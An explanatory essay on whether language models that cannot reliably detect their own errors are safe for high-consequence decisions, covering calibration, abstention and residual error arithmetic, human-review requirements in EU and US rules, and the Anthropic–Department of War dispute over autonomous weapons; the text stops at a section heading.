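# Are AI models that cannot reliably identify their own errors safe for high-consequence decisions?

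## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a request. People use them to summarize records, draft reports, answer questions and recommend what to do next. The text contains mistakes, often with nothing to mark them. These mistakes matter most when people act on the text and an error could kill someone, harm their health, take away their liberty or lose a large sum of money. Engineers, doctors, lawyers and regulators disagree about whether anyone should rely on a model for such decisions, partly because of the words they use.

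In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a model to summarize the forty-page record of a 78-year-old patient who is going home. An early page lists a blood thinner at 5 mg twice a day. In a later note, a doctor halves the dose to 2.5 mg after a test shows weak kidneys. The summary gives the patient's age, diagnoses and allergies correctly, but it gives the dose as 5 mg. The sentence with the wrong dose reads like the sentences around it. A doctor who copies it into the prescription would prescribe twice the correct dose of a drug whose main danger is bleeding.

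A language model builds text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, based on all the text so far. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model learns these probabilities by training on vast amounts of human writing, and then on scored answers. This second stage tends to reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Nothing checks the finished sentence against the facts unless someone adds a step to do so. In the invented case, "5 mg" was a likely continuation because that figure appears in the record, though on the wrong page. The same procedure produced both the correct age and the wrong dose, in the same assured tone.

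A plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a *hallucination*. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the word only for confident errors. They treat a false statement with an appropriate hedge as a hypothesis for the reader to consider. An *omission* is the error of leaving out something that mattered. If the summary had left out both the dose and the kidney test, every sentence in it could have been true, and the doctor would have had no false statement to notice.

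### Making, detecting and correcting an error

*Error self-identification* is a model's ability to tell, without outside help, which of its own outputs are wrong. This is separate from the ability to get an answer right in the first place and the ability to correct a wrong one. For example, a model might flag the 5 mg dose in its finished summary as doubtful, then replace it with 10 mg, which is also wrong.

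Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured the abilities separately on 500 school mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 classed 82% of its own wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku classed 10% as wrong and corrected 29%, probably because a model that reworks a problem sometimes gets the right answer even if it didn't detect the error. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three at 94%, corrected 5 of its 30 errors. These are old models, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how current ones perform. The detection test also used only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. But the gap between detecting and correcting is wide enough to show that nobody can infer one from the other.

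Detecting errors matters more for safety than correcting them, because a model that detects a likely error can stop even if it doesn't know the right answer. *Abstention* means declining to answer, or passing the case to someone else, instead of guessing. In the hospital, the model could abstain by writing "two doses in the record, please check", but only if it had detected the likely error.

### Ten answers at 70%

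Error detection usually produces a confidence in the model's answer, from 0 to 100%, rather than a plain yes or no. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compares three ways to obtain this number: reading the probability the model assigned to its answer, asking the model to state a figure, and asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. In a well-calibrated model, answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer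 has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets seven right, and gives every answer a confidence of 70%. It is perfectly calibrated, because answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones makes 21 pairs. The confidences tie in every pair, and a tie counts as one half, so the AUROC is 10.5 divided by 21, or 0.5. If a doctor has time to check only three of the ten answers, the confidences don't help her choose which ones. Checking three at random would find, on average, fewer than one of the three errors.

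The same ten answers could carry other confidences:

| Confidence attached to the ten answers | Calibration | AUROC | Where the three wrong answers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all ten | Perfect | 10.5/21 = 0.50 | Anywhere |
| 80% on five (four right), 60% on five (three right) | Perfect | 13/21 = 0.62 | Two in the 60% group, one in the 80% group |
| 99% on the seven right, 90% on the three wrong | Poor: 96% on average, with 70% right | 21/21 = 1.00 | All in the 90% group |

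The badly calibrated model in the bottom row is the most useful of the three for finding errors. Once its users notice that the answers it marks "90%" tend to be wrong, they can check only those. A developer can also repair its calibration by rescaling its confidences. Rescaling cannot help separate the top-row model's right answers from its wrong ones, because that model gives every answer the same confidence. Grimbly points out that any rescaling that preserves the order of the confidences leaves the AUROC unchanged.

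So a report that a model is "well calibrated" does not show whether it can find its own errors. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably. Discrimination had generally improved on simulated customer-service tasks but not on general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. Discrimination also depends on when the model is asked for its confidence. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the confidence of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.50 when given before solving the problem and 0.79 when given afterwards.

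When a model has only middling discrimination, abstention withholds many correct answers along with the wrong ones. Yona and colleagues reviewed published measurements on factual questions and found most AUROC values between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only at about 0.95 or higher. A hospital that set such a model to withhold any summary with low confidence would see few wrong doses, but it would also lose many usable summaries.

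### Checks from outside the model

When a model misses its own errors, a person or another tool has to find them. *Human review* is a person examining a model's output, with the power to change or reject it, before it takes effect. For AI systems that European law classes as high-risk, *Article 14* in the European Commission's text of the AI Act requires that the overseer be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output. Review takes more than a signature. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from the US Office of Personnel Management, describes an official who independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the reasoning before adopting the work, which in the hospital example means opening the forty pages.

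Reviewers often do less than that, partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Experiments have measured how strong this bias is. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it, but people can be aware of a bias and still be affected by it.

An *external check* is a test of an output by something that is neither the model that produced it nor a human reviewer, such as a program that verifies a mathematical proof, a lookup in the pharmacy's database, or a second model. Its value depends on whether it fails on different cases from the first model. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same cases, so the second adds little protection. A second model that reads the same forty pages may rely on the same early page and approve the 5 mg. The pharmacy database holds only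 the current prescription, so a lookup there would not repeat that error.

What remains after all of this is the *residual error rate*, the share of all cases in which an error passes every check and is acted on. If the checks fail independently, the rate is a simple product:

residual error rate = model's error rate × share the reviewer misses × share the external check misses

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 4% of the hospital's summaries contain a serious dose error, that the reviewing doctor misses a quarter of those, and that a second model misses a quarter of the errors the doctor missed. The residual rate is 0.04 × 0.25 × 0.25, or one summary in 400. If the second model instead misses every error the doctor misses, the last factor becomes 1 and the rate rises to one in 100. Neither rate depends on the first model knowing when it is wrong. If it could identify its own errors,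 that would add another factor to the product, which would be valuable if the other factors are large but unnecessary if they are tiny.

### Which decisions, and what "safe" can mean

A *high-consequence decision* is one in which a mistake causes serious harm that is hard to reverse, such as a treatment, an arrest, a benefit refusal or a weapon strike. The number of people affected and the time available for correction also matter. A model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, so its errors can affect many more patients than a single doctor's. A claimant can appeal a benefit refusal over weeks, though perhaps without money for rent in the meantime, while a weapon strike may leave only seconds to correct a mistake.

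The EU's AI Act uses a similar list. Article 7 sets out what the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use of AI to the high-risk category, whose rules start to apply in December 2027. The criteria include the intensity of the harm, its potential to affect many people, whether a human can override the output and whether the outcome is easily reversible. Under the article, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, even if technical means exist to undo it.

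*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write technical standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. Some risk always remains, and the task is to reduce it to a level that society accepts. ISO and IEC call it a misunderstanding to take "safe" to mean that nothing seriously bad will happen, as people often do in ordinary speech. For a model, that would mean making no serious errors.

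On that view, a model is safe if it has an *acceptable residual error rate*. Article 9 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, takes this approach. It requires that the remaining risk of a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable" and that developers test against probabilistic thresholds fixed beforehand. Aviation has such a threshold. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. No comparable figure exists for discharge summaries, so somebody has to choose one, and that choice is partly moral.

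"Safe" can also mean *no worse than current practice*. This meaning entered public policy with driverless cars. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) held that licensing them is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving, and that unavoidable residual risks do not then rule it out. British law uses a stricter comparison, which excludes drunk and exhausted drivers. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), aims for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". A hospital must likewise choose whether to compare the model with its best doctor on a quiet morning or with whoever writes the summaries at the end of a night shift.

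A model can be safe under one of these meanings and unsafe under another. Suppose the hospital's doctors, writing summaries unaided, let a serious dose error through in one case in 200, and the hospital accepts at most one in 1,000. The model's rate was one in 400 with independent checks. That fails both the test of no serious errors and the hospital's threshold, but it halves the harm patients now suffer. The rate was one in 100 with fully correlated checks, so the model fails all three tests.

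The main positions in the dispute use different meanings of "safe". Some people hold that a model that cannot tell its errors from its correct answers should not be used for a decision where a single serious error is too many. Others hold that a model may prepare such a decision if a competent person reviews the output before it takes effect and this reduces the remaining error rate to an acceptable level. A third group holds that a model is fit for use if decisions made with it turn out at least as well as decisions made without it, regardless of who or what catches the errors.

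Agreeing on one meaning would narrow the dispute but not end it. The 4% and the two quarters in the invented hospital stand for quantities that someone has to measure in real hospitals, and the three camps expect very different values.

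## The case for keeping such models out of high-consequence decisions

The most cautious camp accepts that everything fails sometimes, including doctors and aircraft engines, but objects to these models because they can fail without any sign that something has gone wrong. Railway engineers wire signals so that a broken cable turns them red and the trains stop. In the invented hospital, no warning appears when the summary gives 5 mg instead of 2.5 mg.

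Rabanser and colleagues found that engineers in both aviation and nuclear power often design a system to enter a safe mode when its uncertainty passes a set limit. These engineers prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. However, a safe mode only helps if something triggers it.

### When to act and when to hand over

C. K. Chow gave this idea a mathematical form in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A machine that reads printed characters can name a character, or reject it and leave it for a person to read. Chow worked out when rejecting is the better choice.

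Suppose that a correct decision costs nothing, handing a case over costs *c*, and acting on a wrong answer costs *L*. If an answer has a probability *p* of being wrong, acting on it costs *p* × *L* on average. That is less than the cost of handing over only when

*p* < *c* / *L*

Suppose an error is 200 times as bad as a referral, which might take ten minutes of a pharmacist's time. The model should then act only on answers with less than a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of being wrong. If an error is 10,000 times as bad as a referral, the threshold drops to 0.01%.

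The rule needs a value of *p* for each case, which is a problem for a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Imagine four models that each face 10,000 cases and get 5% of them wrong, with the same costs of 1 and 200:

| Confidence the model gives | What the rule then does | Errors acted on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every case | Hands over all 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
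| 99.9% on every case | Acts on all 10,000 | 500 | 100,000 |
| High on 8,000 cases (20 wrong), low on 2,000 (480 wrong) | Acts on 8,000, hands over 2,000 | 20 | 6,000 |
| Low on exactly the 500 wrong cases | Acts on 9,500, hands over 500 | 0 | 500 |

Like the model that gave all ten answers 70%, the one in the top row is perfectly calibrated but can't sort its cases by how likely it is to be wrong. It gives every case a 5% chance of error, which is ten times the threshold, so Chow's rule refers them all and the hospital's model never decides anything. For such a model, following the rule has the same result as following the cautious camp's advice. The overconfident model in the second row does ten times as much damage because the rule never refers any of its cases.

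The third row gives less support to the cautious view. That model's imperfect signal still lets 20 errors through, but using it costs 40% less than referring every case. The cost of a referral should also include the mistakes of whoever receives the case. If the pharmacists get 1% of referred cases wrong, each referral costs 1 + 0.01 × 200 = 3, and the threshold rises to 1.5%. People who want to judge models by comparing their results with those of humans rely heavily on this correction.

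### Counting the errors that get through

Few hospitals would depend on the model's flags alone. Suppose that the model flags 60% of its 500 errors, and staff put those 300 right. That leaves 200. A reviewer catches half of these, and the hospital acts on the other 100:

10,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 100

Suppose a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 outputs but flags enough of them that only 1% of the outputs are still wrong after review. If it flagged none, all 500 errors would reach the reviewer. If she caught half, 250 would remain, and the error rate would rise to 2.5%. To bring it back to 1%, she would have to catch 80% of the errors, among 10,000 outputs that all look equally sound.

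Multiplying the rates again assumes that the checks fail independently, which is often too optimistic. Suppose that 300 of the 500 errors are obvious and 200 are subtle, and that the model flags the obvious ones. A reviewer tested on all 500 would catch 210 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, which is still half. But only the subtle ones are left for her to find, so 160 errors get through instead of the 100 predicted by multiplying the rates.

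With the same two catch rates, the number of errors acted on could be anything from 0 to 200. It is 0 if the reviewer catches every error the model misses, and 200 if she catches only errors the model has already flagged. A hospital has to measure the two checks together, not separately, to know where it stands in this range.

Software engineers met this problem decades ago. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program, each written separately by students, run on a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. Students working separately had found the same parts of the task hard.

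### The same error in many places

Institutions that use the same model can also make the same errors. Suppose that each benefits office wrongly refuses 5% of eligible applicants, and that anyone refused at one office can apply at a second. If the two offices make their mistakes independently, the chance that both refuse an eligible applicant is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. If both use the same model and it responds to her file in the same way each time, the chance is one in 20. The second application then gives her no protection, even though each office's error rate is unchanged.

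Employers who all adopt the same algorithm to rank job applicants can make worse choices overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgment. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021).

Advocates of caution tend to overlook an advantage of sharing a model. Once someone discovers a shared error, a single repair can reach every office, which is much faster than retraining thousands of officials. But people often discover errors because two offices disagree about similar cases, and offices that use the same model will disagree less.

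### What a clean test record can prove

Users might still trust a model that gives no warning about individual cases if it almost never fails, but such a low failure rate is difficult to demonstrate.

Suppose a model passes *n* trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

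*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Showing that a model fails in fewer than 0.5% of cases takes 600 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. If the model fails once during testing, the second figure rises to about 47,000.

These are minimum figures. The trials must be independent and resemble the cases the model will meet in use, and whoever scores them must notice every failure. For the hospital's forty-page records, 30,000 trials would mean checking summaries against 1.2 million pages. A new model also needs a new test because, strictly speaking, the old model's clean record is evidence only about the old model. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin noted Anthropic's evidence that nobody can update its Claude models like conventional software. The company has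 to train a new model, which replaces the old one completely.

Two papers from 1993 made this point about ordinary software. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, considered the failure rates required in aviation. By the 3/*n* rule, showing fewer than one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine and 342 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli also rejected the alternative of combining several less reliable programs and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the programs fail independently, and they argued that experiments could not establish independence at such low rates either.

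In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. They found that other evidence, such as a record of good engineering practice, helps but isn't enough to establish ultrahigh dependability.

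Regulators still approve software for airliners, based largely on how engineers specified, wrote and inspected it. The cautious camp replies that a language model has no comparable design to inspect, only billions of learned numbers, so its approval has to depend more on testing. That objection is strong when the tolerable failure rate is one in a billion, but much weaker when it is one in 1,000, which a large hospital could show with 3,000 failure-free trials.

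### Who holds the view, and how far

The best-known scientific statement of this worry is *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues. They compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, graded by how hard people find them. The newer models got more answers right, but they also declined to answer far less often and gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that the older models had avoided.

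The researchers found no level of difficulty low enough to be safe, where either the models made no errors or people checking the answers could spot them. Users couldn't assume that a model that handled hard questions would also get easy ones right.

Those models are now several generations old, and their error rates are out of date. The study still matters for its standard that people in high-stakes fields need to be able to predict where the errors will occur. Zhou and colleagues suggested that developers of specialized models, such as those for medicine, build in a way for the model to decline to answer, or pair it with a separate AI supervisor. They did not conclude that high-stakes fields should do without models.

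People who argue for keeping such models out of high-consequence decisions rarely want to exclude them from all such decisions, and the most prominent of them objected to only one kind of weapon.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

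In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", said that other vendors had never raised them, and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept.

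In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the day before the deadline. He wrote that today's "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved. He added that such weapons could not match the judgment of trained troops, and that the guardrails they would need "don't exist today". He had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

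The refusal was narrow. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy, and conceded that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He listed intelligence analysis and operational planning, where mistakes can also kill people, among the things Claude already did for the military. A day later, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) repeated that the company supported every lawful national security use apart from its two exceptions. Only the weapons exception rested mainly on the risk of error, since the surveillance exception rested mainly on civil liberties.

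Amodei's statement contains no error rates, so outsiders can't apply the arithmetic above to it. It carries some weight because it came from the product's maker and put a large contract at risk. Amodei was judging the systems of February 2026 and expected that judgment to become outdated.

The department's replies were mostly about who gets to decide. Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that Michael accused Amodei of wanting personal control of the US military. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Sean Parnell, a department spokesman, came closest to answering the point about weapons. According to the trade magazine Security Management, he wrote that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and was asking only to use the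 model for "all lawful purposes".

If the department didn't want such weapons, why did it need the restriction gone? Part of the answer is how much is lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the department's own directive permits weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a commander can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy the weapon, which then works alone. Congress had passed no law on the reliability of the department's AI models, so an "all lawful uses" clause would have left the issue to a policy that the department can rewrite. As of April 2026, no frontier model was publicly known to be inside an autonomous weapon.

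On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth ordered that the company be designated a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. In a memorandum written a few days later to justify the label, Michael warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The government has since conceded in court that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other black-box model.

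Others in the industry were divided. OpenAI and xAI accepted contracts for all lawful purposes, Nolan reported, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he would push for the same two limits. More than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. A letter on Senator Markey's website called the two limits "baseline guardrails". Not everyone who supports the limits does so because of reliability, since some people oppose autonomous weapons however accurate they are.

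The courts have also split. Hegseth's department used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found that the department had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

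Amodei and the majority were concerned with different kinds of reliability. Amodei feared that the model would make a mistake, while the majority accepted the department's fear that it would not be available when needed. Neither argument depended on how often Claude would pick the wrong target.

By September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other companies by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Changing suppliers settles the contract dispute but not the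 technical one, because Amodei's claim covered frontier systems in general, not only Anthropic's.

### Where else the warning could come from

The cautious argument proves that some warning of error is needed, but not that the warning must come from the model. Chow's rule works equally well whatever the source of the probability it uses. In the hospital, a simple program could search each record for two different doses of the same drug and send those cases to a pharmacist. If this check caught 60% of the errors and the same reviewer handled the flagged cases, the hospital would act on 100 errors, the same number as with the model's own flags in the count above. The separate AI supervisor that Zhou and colleagues suggested would serve the same purpose.

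Some decisions may not need a warning for each case. If 600 trials without an error show that a model's error rate on one kind of routine summary is below 0.5%, a hospital that considers acting on a wrong summary 200 times as harmful as not acting on a summary can act on all of them, even if the model cannot identify the few that are wrong.

A model's inability to identify its own errors is a reason to keep it out of high-consequence decisions only where reviewers, external checks and testing can't compensate at a reasonable cost. A fully autonomous weapon comes close to meeting that condition. By definition, no person reviews its choice of target. It may have only seconds to run any other check, and there is rarely a record that could confirm whether the person in view is a combatant.

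## The case for using them when a person checks

Most high-consequence decisions leave more time for checking than a weapon strike does. A doctor can reopen the patient's notes before she signs a prescription, and a benefits officer can telephone an applicant. The middle position relies on this time for a qualified person to consider the model's recommendation, make the decision and be responsible for the result. People who hold this view can accept models that cannot reliably identify their own errors, because they expect the reviewer to notice those errors.

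### What a person is supposed to add

A person may know things about a case that aren't in the system's data. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic, not a language model, took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. But benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she correctly reported earning nothing, so she appears to have been overpaid. Officials used to investigate such mismatches by hand, and her payslips would have explained this one. The scheme raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

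A reviewer can also gather new evidence. In the hypothetical hospital, the model has only the forty pages, but the doctor can ask the patient's daughter which pills are in the kitchen cupboard.

Supporters add that a person understands what is at stake. This is a weaker argument, since a model can also recognize that a doubled dose of blood thinner is more serious than a misspelled street name. But a doctor has something to lose, including her license, and she can refuse to sign a prescription. The hospital can try another model if one declines to answer, but the prescription can't be filled until someone qualified signs it.

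A human reviewer can also answer for the decision afterwards. A court can ask the doctor what she read and why she chose 5 mg. Only a person can testify about her reasons or lose the right to practice. Compensation is possible without a reviewer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for wrong advice from its website's chatbot, after the airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

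### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed version of this idea. Article 14, in the European Commission's text, mainly requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret their output correctly, decide not to use them in a particular case, and halt them safely. For remote biometric identification, which picks people out by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can do great harm when they act on it.

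The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

These duties do not apply yet. Most of them were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also softened a general duty on staff training, which once required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support this, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into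 force, amending the AI Act*.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and working context as causes of automation bias. They also question whether making overseers aware of the bias is enough. For example, a developer can add an on-screen warning, but the hospital decides how many AI-generated summaries a doctor has to approve in an hour.

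Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

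Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Organizations could easily avoid the rule if an employee's click counted as human involvement. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the reviewer must therefore have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The *SCHUFA* case (2023) began when a lender refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency had scored her. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a language model's recommendation could count as an automated decision if the official who receives it almost always follows it.

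Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed a new version in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments had agreed on a position but still had to negotiate the final law. The 2018 wording remains in force until those talks end.

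Britain used to generally prohibit solely automated decisions, but now permits them subject to safeguards, including meaningful human review. Its data protection regulator spoke with more than 30 employers and reported in March 2026 that most did not realize they were making solely automated decisions without the required safeguards.

### Doctors, lawyers and customers

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software that made it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

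The FDA explains how it interprets this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance revised in January 2026. It recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of the data and logic behind the software's recommendations, the validation results, and any relevant patient information that is missing. Software for time-critical decisions does not qualify, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its recommendations independently.

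Nobody can fully explain why a language model chose 5 mg over 2.5 mg, but the software could show the doctor every passage in the record that mentions the drug, and she could work out the dose from those. Whether she does matters a lot, because software that meets the conditions for exemption can reach hospitals without the FDA examining how often it is wrong, and her review then takes the place of the FDA's.

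Lawyers have a similar duty. The American Bar Association (ABA) published *Formal Opinion 512* in 2024, after courts began penalizing lawyers for citing cases chatbots had invented. It warns that a lawyer who relies on a model's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could violate the duty of competence. The opinion is advisory, but courts and state regulators can discipline lawyers under the professional rules it interprets.

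The appropriate amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. In one of the ABA's examples, a lawyer uses a model to summarize many long contracts. She doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has already checked the model's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. By the 3/*n* rule, 50 summaries without an error are compatible with an error rate of about 6%, or 60 bad summaries in 1,000 contracts. That error rate might be acceptable for sorting the contracts by subject, but not for assuring a buyer that none of them contains a ruinous clause.

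AI companies put comparable duties in their terms of use. Under the version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025, a business that uses AI to give consumers advice in fields such as law, health care, insurance and finance must have a qualified professional review the content or decision before it is final. The business must also disclose that it uses AI, and it is responsible for the accuracy of what it provides. The policy does not describe what the review should involve.

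### Five conditions for a meaningful check

These rules have different purposes, but together they contain five conditions. The reviewer needs the *competence* to recognize a mistake, enough *time* to look for one, and the *information* that would reveal it. She also needs the *independence* to form her own view from the evidence, instead of starting from the model's answer and looking for reasons to accept it. Finally, she needs the *power to override* the output without needing permission or being punished for the delay.

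| Rule | Competence | Time | Information | Independence | Power to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence and training | Only "necessary support" | The system's limits and how to read its output | Awareness of automation bias; two separate checks for biometric matches | Yes, including a way to stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Competence to change the decision | Not mentioned | All the relevant data | No token gestures | Authority to change the decision |
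| FDA guidance | A health professional | Excludes time-critical uses | The basis for the recommendation | No primary reliance on the software | The clinician decides |
| ABA opinion | A lawyer who understands the tool's limits | No minimum | Depends on the tool and task | Independent verification | The lawyer's own judgment |
| Anthropic's policy | A qualified professional | Only that review comes first | Not specified | Not specified | Implied by review before the decision is final |

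Time for checking gets the least attention, probably because it is the most expensive thing to provide. Suppose thirty patients go home each day and reading a full record takes forty minutes. Checking every summary against its record would take twenty hours a day, and the doctors might as well write the summaries themselves. If the software lists every mention of each drug, and checking the list takes six minutes per patient, the total falls to three hours. The model is worth using only if checking its work takes less time than doing the work, so hospitals will always be tempted to rush the check.

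Making a check quick can also make it less independent of the model. Many products link each statement in a summary to its source. In the hospital's case, the link beside "5 mg" would take the doctor to the early page, which gives the dose as 5 mg. Even if she were competent and had enough time and the power to override the model, she would still approve the wrong dose, because the model selected the evidence she saw.

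### Green's objection

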